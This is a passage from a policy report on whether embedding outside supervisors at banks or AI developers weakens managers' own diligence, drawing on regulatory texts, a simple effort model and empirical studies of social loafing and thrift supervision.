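An AI company's process is harder to judge than a bank's. Banks and nuclear plants have widely accepted measures of risk, but AI researchers do not yet agree on how to measure a model's safety, so a developer could follow its procedures perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Supporters reply that this uncertainty is a reason for a flexible supervisor rather than fixed rules. But a supervisor who doubts the company's tests will probably have to run her own, and the more she runs, the easier it is for the company to leave testing to her.

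The other claim is that supervisors gain little from being based at the company. A supervisor can read logs, join meetings and question staff from her own office. The main exception is close study of a model's internal workings, which she should do on the company's premises so that no copy of the model has to leave. If this is right, an agency could get most of the benefits of embedding without having its staff work alongside the people they oversee. Its staff would miss some chance remarks, which might be very useful at a company whose written reports leave things out.

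### How much of the dilution argument survives

A written finding deals well with the worry about shared blame on the matters it covers, because managers who ignored a clear warning can hardly blame the officer who gave it. The finding also makes punishment easier, because the agency can penalise managers for ignoring its officer without having to explain why she accepted what they did.

Most of what a supervisor sees never becomes a finding, however. World Commerce Review's *The paradox of perfect supervision* describes how banks disclose far more than their supervisors can examine in real time. After a crisis, people search the disclosures and find warning signs that look obvious in hindsight. The disclosures then become a reason to blame the supervisors, and responsibility is shared. The access that makes managers' duty enforceable therefore also gives them an excuse, unless the law or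 the board refuses to accept it. A supervisor could try to protect herself by reporting everything as a finding, but managers would then not know which of the hundreds of findings mattered.

The case for strengthening only partly answers the worry that managers will work to satisfy findings instead of reducing risk. Unexpected questions and an examination of the whole risk process help, because managers cannot satisfy either by working through last year's list of findings. Barr's ratings make the problem worse, because if a bank needs a good rating before it can buy a competitor, its managers will put the examiners' concerns first, which is useful only when the examiners have picked the right ones.

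Whether managers will leave the checking to the supervisor depends on what she checks. At the company where internal review of training runs shrank to a formality because an evaluator was reading the same plans, the evaluator would have had a good chance of noticing this if she had been examining the review itself.

Supporters of strong supervision disagree on this point. Barr objected to the Federal Reserve's plan to stop examiners repeating the internal audit's check of a fix, although that duplication could lead a bank to spend less on its auditors. He cited the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2018 the agency's inspector general criticised its examiners for sometimes accepting the companies' own validation of a fix without checking it independently, because the agency had set no preconditions for using the auditors'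 work. The plan Barr opposed did set one, a satisfactory rating for the bank's internal audit, so the precedent is weaker evidence against the plan than he suggested.

Examining the process does not remove the problem entirely. A developer whose risk process has just passed an examination may relax, and its engineers may hear only that the supervisor was satisfied. Managers may also believe both that the supervisor will catch them if they cut corners, which gives them a reason to be careful, and that she will catch any danger they overlook, which gives them a reason not to be. Neither Barr's speech nor Wills's list of drawbacks helps predict which belief will have more effect on a manager with a deadline.

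## The case that it depends on what the supervisor is allowed to do

On the third view, whether embedding a supervisor weakens or strengthens management depends on what the supervisor is allowed to do. Managers who need her signature have more reason to leave decisions to her than managers whose supervisor only reads the minutes. If she observes, tests and advises, managers still make the decisions and should bear the consequences. Once she approves plans or runs a control, managers can fairly say that part of the decision is hers.

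Many regulatory systems contain a stricter version of this view, in which the firm has the prime responsibility for its risks and the supervisor checks how well the firm meets that responsibility without taking it over. How strict this version is depends on each system's wording.

### Five versions of the principle

Countries with nuclear plants put the principle into a treaty, the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Article 9 requires each country to ensure that "prime responsibility" for a plant's safety rests with the company that holds the licence, and to take steps to see that the company meets it. The regulator can still inspect the plant and suspend, change or revoke the licence, and no plant may run without one. The treaty defines a licence as an authorisation "to have the responsibility" for designing, building or running the plant. On that definition, a regulator that licenses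 a plant gives the company responsibility rather than relieving it of some.

The first of the ten principles in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) is that the licence holder keeps the prime responsibility for safety for as long as the plant exists. This responsibility "cannot be delegated", although designers and contractors have duties of their own. An operator without a licence is still responsible. Nobody may build or start up a plant before showing the regulator that the safety measures are adequate, so the firm stays fully responsible even though the supervisor has the power of approval. A footnote allows that the government or an employer may sometimes assume the responsibility instead.

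Bank supervisors from more than 90 jurisdictions endorsed a similar rule in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), the international minimum standard for bank supervision. A supervisor must determine whether a bank follows its own risk policies, but the board and senior management remain responsible for making sure that it does. After consulting on a draft, the committee also stressed that the board is ultimately responsible for the bank's business strategy. Supervisors likewise may hire outside experts but may not outsource their own responsibilities to them.

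The British wording is weaker. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* includes senior management's responsibility for complying with regulatory requirements in a list of principles for financial regulators to consider. This places no new duty on managers, although separate rules now put personal duties on some of them. The principle also concerns compliance, which is narrower than safety. The FCA, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, explains the principle by saying that holding senior managers responsible for risk management and controls helps keep its own intervention proportionate.

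An older American version came with conditions. Under the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (1996), a handbook for examiners of national banks, examiners did not substitute their judgment for the bankers' if the bank was:

- following sound fundamental principles;
- managing and controlling risk appropriately;
- taking action to correct problems;
- cooperating in correcting violations of law or regulation.

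A badly run bank could therefore lose some of its freedom to decide, and the examiner judged whether it had. Under the nuclear texts, by contrast, a company keeps its responsibility however badly it behaves. The handbook's conditions concern who makes a decision, not who answers for it. Elsewhere the handbook makes bank managers responsible for controlling risks, but only in general terms that leave open who answers for a decision an examiner has made in their place.

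Suppose an examiner orders a bank to sell a portfolio of loans and the sale loses a lot of money. On a strict reading of prime responsibility, the bank's managers still answer for the loss. If responsibility depends on the supervisor's powers, the examiner should answer for the order and the managers only for how they carried it out. The second view seems fairer, but the strict reading has the practical advantage that managers can't escape blame by getting a supervisor involved.

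### Letting the firm write the plan

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described the theory behind this division of work in a 2003 article on what they called management-based regulation. They distinguished three points at which a government can intervene. It can tell a firm how to act, such as which safety valve to install. It can set a result, such as a maximum level of pollution, and let the firm work out how to achieve it. Or it can require the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them, and follow that plan. Officials then check the plan and the firm's records.

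Coglianese and Lazer thought that planning requirements suited industries where firms differ a lot and results are hard to measure. One technical rule won't fit such varied firms, and officials cannot simply set a target for results that are hard to measure. Banks meet both conditions, because they run very different businesses and a good profit one year is little evidence of how likely a disaster is in the next.

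The approach also addresses part of the Robens committee's complaint about British safety law. A manager who wrote the plan can hardly see it as imposed by outsiders, and he probably knows the hazards better than an official would. If the plan turns out to be bad, he can't blame the government for choosing the wrong equipment.

A firm can write an excellent plan and ignore it, so officials have to check what people actually do. Officials can also end up making the firm's decisions for it, which is harder to see. This happens if they keep sending a plan back until it matches the one they would have written, even though it still carries the firm's name.

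Bank supervisors also reward good management. According to guidelines on the Bank for International Settlements website, a supervisor may be able to rely more on a well-governed bank's internal processes. The Federal Reserve, for example, relies on internal auditors when their work is satisfactory. This gives managers a reason to run good controls, because good controls lead to fewer visits. But it also makes the supervisor's view of the bank less independent, because more of it comes from the bank.

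### Supervisors as a fourth line of defence

A firm's three lines of defence are the business unit, the risk function and internal audit. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) proposes adding supervisors and external auditors as a fourth. Arndorfer worked at the BIS and Minto at Utrecht University. A BIS institute published the paper, but as their own view. They say there had been little systematic analysis of how the design of a bank's control system affects its governance, despite much research on internal audit after the financial crisis. Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog (2016) describes the aim as closer cooperation, with supervisors and external auditors becoming an "inherent part" of the internal control system.

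Auditors and examiners who cooperate could find problems that none of them would find alone. An internal auditor may notice that prices reach a bank's trading system late. The external auditor may have seen a few odd valuations in the accounts, and the examiner may remember that a similar fault hid large losses at another bank. Together, these minor observations would suggest an urgent need to check for hidden losses.

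Making the supervisor a line of defence is a bigger step than asking her to exchange information. *The three lines of defence*, an article in the trade press, says the three lines in the existing model already share responsibility for managing risk. A fourth line gives each of them another party to rely on. It also gives the supervisor conflicting jobs, because she has to judge, as a public official, a control system that she helps to make work.

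Nuclear regulators have their own idea of successive defences, called defence in depth, in which several independent levels of protection must all fail before anyone comes to harm. The IAEA lists good management, a suitable site and design, and procedures for normal operation and for accidents as the sources of this protection, but does not list the regulator. It also requires the levels to be independent. A bank examiner who relies on internal audit would not meet that requirement, because an error by the auditor could mislead the examiner too.

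Most of the benefit of a fourth line comes from sharing information. Examiners and auditors could do that at a regular meeting, and the bank would have no reason to describe the examiner as one of its defences.

### A trading limit at five levels

Suppose a bank lets its currency traders hold positions that it estimates could lose up to $20 million on a very bad day. The board decides how much risk the bank will take, the risk function turns that into a limit, and the head of the trading desk keeps the desk within it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects the right level of management to authorise any breach of the limit and follow it up.

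An examiner who only observes reads the weekly reports and sees that the desk went over its limit six times last month, each time with a manager's consent. She has learned something about the bank without deciding anything.

If she can also test, she recalculates the desk's positions for a sample of days and finds two unreported breaches. Federal Reserve examiners routinely check whether a bank keeps to its internal limits. The bank's managers now know that its reports are unreliable, and they still decide what to do about the reports, the traders and the limit.

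Next she advises the chief risk officer that $15 million would be more prudent. He can accept her advice, or explain why he disagrees and keep the limit at $20 million. The choice is his as long as he really can refuse.

Instead of giving advice, the supervisor could issue a matter requiring attention and require the bank to report every breach on the same day. She would then have decided that the bank must fix its reporting, while leaving it to decide how. The managers are to blame if the new reports don't work. But if late reporting was never the important problem, the supervisor should explain why she made them spend their time on it.

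The supervisor starts to share in the decision about the limit itself when the bank needs her approval to raise it. Suppose the bank asks for $30 million and she agrees. She could have stopped the increase, so she has to explain why she didn't. But the managers chose to ask for it, and they choose how much of the limit the traders use. By agreeing, she accepts $30 million as tolerable but doesn't recommend that the bank risk it.

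Supervisors can also set the limit themselves, and under the Basel Committee's principles they should have the power to limit any of a bank's material exposures. If the examiner imposes a limit of $15 million, she must be able to defend that figure. The bank can still choose a lower limit, such as $10 million, so its managers still have to ask whether $15 million is too much. If she instead ordered the bank to sell a particular position by Friday, its managers would not have that choice.

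At the last level, the examiner's office runs the software that blocks any trade over the limit. If the software misses one, she is responsible. The managers remain responsible for what their traders attempt and for sending her accurate data. Somebody else has to examine the software, because she can't credibly examine her own control.

### When advice becomes an order

The main objection is that neither a treaty nor a job description controls how people behave. A trader who assumes the examiner has checked his desk's reports will still assume so even if Article 9 or a Basel footnote makes his employer responsible.

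Advice can also be hard to refuse. The chief risk officer could decline to lower the limit, but he knows that the examiner's agency also rates the bank's management and decides whether the bank may buy a competitor. The Basel Committee's list of tools supervisors may use against risky practices includes withholding approval of acquisitions and restricting managers' powers. If the examiner suggests $15 million at three meetings in a row, the risk officer will probably give in, even if he still thinks $20 million is right. He then regards the limit as hers, while she can say she only gave advice. This is worse than open approval, because she has made the decision without openly taking responsibility for it.

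The texts give him little protection. Under the OCC's old handbook, a bank kept its freedom to decide partly by "taking action to correct problems", and an examiner could call the $20 million limit a problem. The Basel Committee wants supervisors to raise concerns early and require banks to address them, so a supervisor who follows that standard has little room to raise a concern and let the bank decline to act on it.

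Defenders of the principle can reply that it identifies who should face the consequences and was never a prediction about behaviour. Somebody still has to impose those consequences, which is why Article 9 also obliges countries to see that the licence holder meets its responsibility. A regulator who never fines a plant or suspends a licence has carried out only half of the article.

Supervisors can say in writing whether each comment is advice or a requirement, and then accept a bank's decision to refuse the advice. The rule that the OCC and the FDIC adopted in August 2026 does this by barring examiners from tracking what a bank does with an informal observation. An examiner who believes that a $20 million limit is dangerous should use her power to impose a lower one and defend it openly. The bank can help by recording its own reasons for the limit it picks, and an examiner's suggestion should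 not count as one.

An agency could also count how often banks reject its advice. If banks accepted all 200 recommendations it made last year, they were probably treating the advice as orders, unless every recommendation was right.

These remedies work better against hidden orders than against reliance. The chief risk officer will know which comments he can refuse, but his traders may never see those comments, and managers can leave the checking to someone with no powers. The silent evaluator at the AI company may have had no right to stop the training run, but if the managers believed she would have stopped a dangerous one, they had as much reason to relax as if she had the power to do so.

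## Do managers try less when someone else is also checking?

A manager who knows that an outside evaluator will read his plan for a training run has a reason to take more care, because she may expose a flaw he missed. He also has a reason to take less care, because she may stop a flawed run in time. A small model, made up for this report, can illustrate which effect is larger, but its numbers don't describe any real firm.

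### The manager's choice

A plan contains one dangerous flaw, which the manager finds with probability e, his level of effort. His effort costs him c·e²/2, so each extra bit costs more than the last, and a higher c makes any level of effort more costly. If he finds the flaw, he fixes it and bears no further cost.

If he misses it, the supervisor catches it with probability s. He then pays a penalty P, which could be a fine, a bad rating or an awkward meeting with the board. If she misses it too, the flaw escapes and causes a loss L. The manager bears bL, where b is the share of the blame that stays with management. His expected cost is therefore:

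c·e²/2 + (1 − e) × [sP + (1 − s)bL]

The square bracket is what a missed flaw costs him on average. A little more effort costs him c·e per unit and saves him the amount in the bracket, so he does best where the two are equal:

e = [sP + (1 − s)bL] / c

Now suppose the supervisor gets better at finding flaws. Each flaw she catches costs the manager P instead of bL, so if b stays the same, his effort changes by (P − bL)/c for each unit increase in s. He tries less if P is below bL, because missing a flaw now costs him less, and harder if P is above bL.

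A flaw escapes only if both people miss it, which happens with probability (1 − e)(1 − s). The table gives some results for c = 100 and L = 60.

| Case | s | b | P | Effort (e) | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0 | 1 | – | 0.60 | 40% |
| Supervisor with a small penalty | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 0.35 | 32.5% |
| The same, with half the blame gone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.20 | 40% |
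| Supervisor with a large penalty | 0.5 | 1 | 80 | 0.70 | 15% |
| Supervisor relying on the firm's evidence | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 0.475 | 39.4% |
| The same, with half the blame gone | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.25 | 56% |

When the penalty is small, the manager's effort falls by almost half. This is dilution, but the supervisor's checking more than makes up for it, so fewer flaws escape.

The gain disappears if the supervisor's presence also lets management avoid half the blame. The firm benefits because its spending on care, c·e²/2, drops from 18 to 2, but the public is no safer than before and must pay the supervisor.

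A large enough penalty makes the manager try harder than he would alone. A penalty of 60 is enough to hold his effort at 0.60 if management keeps all the blame, but it has to be 90 if management keeps only half. Supervision raises effort only when the manager would lose more from the supervisor finding the flaw than from the accident, so a penalty heavy enough to work also gives him a reason to show her less. An agency can weaken that reason by punishing concealment separately, or by going easier on problems that managers report themselves, as the Federal Reserve's April 2026 memo does.

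A supervisor who relies on the firm's own evidence will tend to miss what the manager missed, so in the table she has half the usual chance of catching a flaw. Almost as many flaws then escape as with no supervisor. A supervisor who caught only a tenth of the flaws the manager missed would make things slightly worse, with 40.5 per cent of flaws escaping. If the manager bears only half as much blame once a supervisor is involved, she must catch at least half of what the manager misses to leave the public no worse off than without her.

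The results look quite different for a firm that bears little of the loss. Suppose management would pay only 10 if the flaw escaped, and the penalty is also 10. Effort is then 0.10 with or without a supervisor, because it was already low. A supervisor who catches half the missed flaws cuts escapes from 90 per cent to 45 per cent. This may be the closest case to a frontier AI developer, which faces little regulation so far.

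The model also assumes that the supervisor's own effort never changes, although she could start to rely on the manager. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) lets everyone adjust their effort. Several identical checkers look for an error independently, and all of them suffer if it gets past everyone. A checker faces no penalty for an error that a colleague catches, so P is zero. Each new checker then makes all the others try less, but whether more errors get through depends on how much effort it takes to be more careful. If halving your chance of missing an error always takes the same amount of effort, the formula implies that ten checkers let through as many errors as one. Adding checkers reduces errors if each further halving takes more effort than the last, and increases them if it takes less.

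### More guards at nuclear plants

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire, partly because guards may shirk when they can count on each other.

His example starts with a single guard who is 75 per cent effective. Each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, two together are 84 per cent effective. Four are barely better than one, at 76 per cent, and five are only 56 per cent effective. With six guards, nobody makes any effort and the site is undefended.

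Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other but showed how much the result depends on the assumed rate of shirking. If each new guard reduces the others' remaining effectiveness by 15 per cent, instead of by 15 percentage points, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and then declines slowly. If the figure is 5 per cent, the force soon becomes almost fully effective and stays that way. No public data showed which assumption was right. Bunn thought Sagan's was less plausible, since people with experience of securing such places often use large forces. That is fairly weak evidence, because those people could all be making the same mistake.

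Extra guards could also make each guard better. Some guards at American plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. Likewise, a safety officer whom the chief executive always overrules may stop looking for problems, then start again once a supervisor takes his findings seriously. In the model, that would be like needing less effort to achieve the same result.

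Bunn also described ways that adding people can do harm even if nobody shirks. Plants that needed guards quickly might shorten training, make existing guards work longer hours, or compete for the same recruits and accept worse ones. Embedding could have a similar side effect in AI. If evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of specialists, a developer's safety team may weaken as its best people leave to become evaluators.

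Bunn's answer to the lack of data was to compare how guard forces of different sizes performed in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already carried out. An AI developer could run a similar test by planting flaws in the plans for training runs and counting how many its own reviewers found, with and without an evaluator reading the same plans. Guards know when a mock attack is happening, so they probably shirk less than usual. The developer would get a better answer if it didn't tell its reviewers which plans contained flaws.

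### Two people, one task

Psychologists call this kind of slackening "social loafing" and have measured it in tasks where two people check the same machine. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), had 36 people, nearly all students, work in a simulated control room for a chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed the coolant and checked an automatic system's diagnoses against the raw data. The researchers told each person in one group that they were solely responsible for the checks. They told the other group that a partner at the next workstation was doing the same checks and that only the team's result would count.

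People who thought they were alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. When the researchers combined the two partners' checks, a pair had covered 125. That was not significantly more than one person working alone, but with so few participants, a modest gain could easily have gone undetected. If each partner had worked as hard as the people alone and chosen their checks at random, a pair would have covered about 137.

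People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less, so a longer session might have produced a bigger gap. People with a partner did not report significantly less motivation than people working alone. If the same is true of managers, a survey asking whether they rely on the supervisor won't reveal much.

Under the experiment's rules, if one partner caught an error, the check counted as done for both, so people lost nothing by relying on their partner. This means P was zero, and the model predicts that people will try less.

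In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel told one group of partners that the researchers would track each person's checks and report them back afterwards. This reduced the loss of effort that came from sharing the task. Cymek tested the same remedy in two experiments, described in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the task without expecting individual feedback found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs together did no better than one person. People who expected feedback worked about as hard as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than one person did.

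The feedback worked even without a fine or a threat of dismissal. That suggests P could be quite small and still keep people alert, at least when the loss they would otherwise face is also small. It also suggests that a supervisor should record who missed a flaw as well as whether somebody caught it. If the record shows only that "the review process" found nine problems out of ten, readers can't tell that the evaluator found eight of them.

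Other research gives little support for second checkers in general. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched for studies outside healthcare and found nine: two from aviation, three of tasks in chemical manufacturing, and four of proofreading or searching images. Surprisingly, none found that two people detected errors better than one, though nine studies, mostly of only fair quality, are limited evidence about a practice that dangerous industries have used for decades.

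### Copying the first check

A second checker adds little if she starts from the first one's answer. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, describes observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of the required double checks, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. In most, what the first nurse said or did influenced the second. These checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

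*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, gives some reasons why the second check there was "performative at best". The wards lacked the people and time to do it properly, and some nurses thought it unnecessary for familiar medicines and patients. One nurse said of a dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An evaluator who has read dozens of nearly identical plans for training runs could easily think the same about the next one.

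Bank examiners who start from management's own assessment face this problem too, though their tests should make them more useful than a nurse who only adds her signature. In the model's worst case, the supervisor copies the firm's answer and catches nothing, but her presence still lets management avoid half the blame. The manager's effort then falls to 0.30 and 70 per cent of flaws escape, compared with 40 per cent without a supervisor.

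How closely the two checkers work together also matters. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs on a 32-minute simulation, looking for trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. This suggests a risk in seating evaluators beside the engineers, since they will naturally discuss a plan while both are reading it. An evaluator could avoid some of the problem by writing down her own concerns before asking the engineers for theirs. She could still ask them questions afterwards, as she must if the plan leaves things out.

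The same participants were less accurate on tasks that needed critical analysis than on simple matching tasks. Both the manager and the evaluator are therefore more likely to miss something when deciding whether a new AI model's safeguards are good enough, which is mostly analysis, than when comparing a bank's trades with a limit, which is mostly matching.

### Managers who care anyway

The manager in the model is careful only because he would have to pay for a mistake. Real managers may also want to do a good job or avoid hurting people, and supervision could weaken that motive. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in a 2006 experiment, "The Hidden Costs of Control." One player could require a second player to do a minimum amount for him or leave the amount open. The second player then decided how much to do. Most did less when the first player imposed a minimum than when he trusted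 them to choose.

The players saw control as a sign of distrust. Bank managers may not see an official that way when the law sends one to every large bank, regardless of what anyone thinks of its managers. An AI company's safety team might feel distrusted, though, if its own chief executive brought in an evaluator after rejecting the team's advice. The kind of control matters too. An evaluator who only reads a plan leaves the team free to do more than the minimum, but one who sets the conditions for every run may teach the team to do only what she asks.

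Working with others can also increase effort. The University of Münster's *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen* describes laboratory and field studies in which people tried harder because they felt responsible for others in the group, or thought the group could not do without them. It also lists a 2022 article by Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues. According to its title, groups in field settings often show effort gains instead of social loafing. An evaluator might get some of this benefit by telling the engineers exactly what she isn't checking, so they know that nobody will check those parts unless they do.

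### What students can't show about executives

In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek called the laboratory setting the main limitation of a later study, in which people inspected products with a robot partner. She said researchers needed to test skilled workers in real workplaces. Participants in a laboratory know that someone is watching them, so they probably loaf less than they would at work. On the other hand, the students in the control-room experiment were working for €15 or course credit, so they had much less reason to be careful than an executive who could lose her job over an accident.

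A manager also has years to learn what the supervisor usually catches. If the supervisor finds every problem for two years, relying on her will start to look sensible, but one embarrassing miss might end the habit. A 48-minute session is too short to show either effect.

An executive also doesn't usually check anything herself. She mostly contributes by deciding budgets, staffing and deadlines. A student who loafs skips a few clicks and can do better on the next diagnosis. But an executive who closes a review team because an evaluator has arrived removes hundreds of checks at once, and rehiring the team may take a year if the evaluator leaves. Banks are a more realistic test because governments have both added and cut supervision there.

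The most serious gap is that the partners in these experiments were equals who could not punish each other, so the experiments mostly tested what happens when P is zero or very small. They support the model's prediction that people then try less, but they provide almost no evidence about a supervisor who can delay a product or get someone dismissed, which is the case supporters of strong supervision have in mind.

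The students also could not change the rules. An executive can negotiate which plans the evaluator sees, decide how much time her staff spend answering questions, and keep a record of every meeting where the evaluator did not object. She can lower both s and b before anything goes wrong.

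## What happened at banks when supervision was added, cut or moved on site

Supervisors spend the most time at banks that worry them, so heavily supervised banks often look worse than lightly supervised ones, even if supervision helps them. To find out what supervision does, researchers need banks that got more or less of it for reasons unrelated to their risks.

### An office moves to Dallas

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly lent the money to home buyers. The regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was based in Little Rock, Arkansas, until it moved to Dallas in 1983. Texas had wanted the move since the 1950s. The official reason was Dallas's better transport links, including a major airport.

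The move took only a few months, and the bank offered its staff little money to relocate. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Almost all of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Only two field supervisors remained for nearly 500 thrifts, and they divided the five states between them. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered a normal load. A separate group of examiners, who checked the thrifts' accounts for breaches of the rules, lost fewer people, but examinations fell by 28 per cent, and many of those that remained lasted only part of a day.

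Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment. They compared federally chartered thrifts in the five states with federally chartered thrifts in the rest of the country, which followed the same rules but kept their supervisors. For each outcome, they estimated the effect of losing supervision roughly like this:

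effect = (after − before in the five states) − (after − before elsewhere)

For example, if risky investments rose from 10 to 16 per cent of assets in the five states and from 8 to 9 per cent elsewhere, the effect would be 5 percentage points. Subtracting the rise elsewhere removes the effect of anything that affected thrifts everywhere, such as a change in interest rates.

These results come from *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018), an earlier version of the study. Capital here means the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do.

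| Outcome | Change compared with thrifts elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments, as a share of assets | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and more than 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | Up 15 to 21 per cent |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Capital without accounting devices, as a share of assets | Down about 1 percentage point |

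The risky investments were mostly loans for commercial property, land and construction, which Congress had only recently let thrifts make on a large scale. Few thrift managers knew the business. The last two rows suggest that managers also made their weakening thrifts look stronger on paper by counting items such as goodwill and deferred losses as capital.

The five states included big oil producers, and the price of oil was falling, so Kandrac and Schlusche checked whether oil could explain the results. Arkansas and neighbouring Missouri both depended little on oil, but only Missouri kept its supervisors. Thrifts in Arkansas still took on more risk than those in Missouri. Similar commercial banks in the five states had other supervisors and showed no such increase in risk-taking.

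Early in 1986, the other eleven regions promised 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign in the five states. Examinations more than tripled from their 1985 level, enforcement actions rose 76 per cent, and staff made over 500 criminal referrals. The extra risk-taking then stopped.

These visitors had no previous knowledge of the thrifts, whereas one of the main attractions of embedding is that a supervisor gets to know a firm over time. They were still able to stop things getting worse because they had enough authority, although Kandrac and Schlusche think people who knew the thrifts might have achieved more.

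Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the two years of weak supervision led to about 24 extra failures, which cost the government's insurance fund some $5.4 billion. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the extra risk made thrifts in the five states fail as often as similar risks did elsewhere. The supervisors who remained were also slow to close thrifts that were beyond saving. Among thrifts that failed, those in the five states were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have had less capital than the rules required a year before failing.

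On average, thrift managers became less careful after they lost their supervisors. This is fairly good evidence against strong dilution, because if managers had been leaving risk to the supervisors, some of them should have become more careful. But thrift owners had little to lose, since deposits were insured and capital averaged only about 3.5 per cent of assets by the mid-1980s. In the model from the previous section, a firm that bears little of the loss makes little effort whether or not it is supervised.

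Kandrac and Schlusche partly tested this explanation. After the supervisors left, thrifts with more capital took on about as much extra risk as the others. If the explanation were complete, they should have taken on less, because their owners had more to lose.

### Banks that rank high in their district

A thrift with almost no supervisor is an extreme case. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) examines the more ordinary case of a bank that gets extra attention from supervisors.

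The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, whose boundaries date from 1913 and no longer match where the big banks are. At the end of 2014, the largest bank holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A company with $20 billion would be one of the most important in St Louis but hardly stand out in New York. Hirtle and her colleagues expected each district's supervisors to concentrate on its largest companies, however large or small those were nationally.

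Confidential timesheets from 2006 to 2014 showed that the five largest companies in a district, and any others close in size to the fifth, got more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and risk would predict. The researchers then matched these companies with similar ones that ranked lower in size in other districts.

Problem loans made up a 15 to 25 per cent smaller share of lending at the companies that got more attention, and those companies' earnings were steadier. A 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours went with an estimated 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings. The safer companies were just as profitable and didn't grow significantly more slowly. Barr cited this research in his defence of supervision.

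Matching can't rule out every other explanation. The leading bank in a region may have loyal customers and a valuable name, which would give its managers a reason to be careful even without supervision. Hirtle and colleagues tried to allow for this by also matching on measures such as the ratio of a company's market value to its book value, and got similar results. They accept that these advantages could still explain part of the difference.

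The matching also removed the very largest banks, because no similar bank existed elsewhere. Those banks have the biggest permanent teams of supervisors, so the study is weakest on the kind of supervision that most resembles embedding. It shows that more hours of supervision help at medium-sized and fairly large banks, but not whether adding examiners to an already large team at a giant bank helps or gets in the way.

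Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Rezende and Wu studied banks just above or below the size threshold for more frequent examinations, and linked frequent examinations to higher profits and smaller loan losses. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied banks whose nearest supervisory office had closed, as did Hagendorff, Lim and Armitage. According to Hirtle and her colleagues, both groups' results suggest that the banks took more risk and became less profitable. These findings count against the view that banks would manage themselves better if supervisors left them alone.

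Many of these researchers work for the agencies they are judging. Kandrac and Schlusche were at the Federal Reserve Board, and Hirtle and her colleagues were at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat a study based on confidential timesheets. The thrift study is easier to trust in both respects, because it used financial reports and concerned a different agency, which no longer exists.

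The benefits also depend on the state of the economy, emerging when an industry is in a downturn (Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues, *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?*, 2020). A study that covered only good years could wrongly conclude that supervision was a waste of money. Supervisors seem to make a similar mistake. Beyhaghi, Chae, Curti and Gerlach found in a January 2026 paper that examiners become stricter after a period of stress and more permissive during an expansion, when banks make many of the loans that later go bad.

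### What supervisors can see from inside

None of these studies compares supervisors inside a bank with equally many supervisors outside it. The thrifts lost their supervisors' visits, phone calls and office work all at once, so the thrift study can't show how much the visits mattered. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, still cites it in his 2026 article *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* as evidence that on-site examination makes supervision more effective.

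Tarullo has a better argument for access to a bank's inner workings. Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, the way an environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney. Regulators can only limit things that usually go with risk, and banks can find ways round the limits. Early international rules required no capital against a promise to lend a customer money if the promise lasted a year or less, so banks made a lot of promises that lasted just under a year. Two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and reported this pattern, which the public couldn't see.

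Regulators later began to count all binding promises to lend. Tarullo says one now hears that some banks offer lines of credit that are officially "uncommitted", while quietly assuring customers that they will honour them. These lines don't appear in the banks' formal reports to regulators, but an official who can talk to the lending staff may find out about them.

A manager who gives such assurances is hiding a risk from the supervisor, or at least not mentioning it, rather than leaving risk control to her. Access therefore helps most with managers who try to avoid supervision, while the dilution argument is about managers who rely on it.

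### Safer banks with less careful managers?

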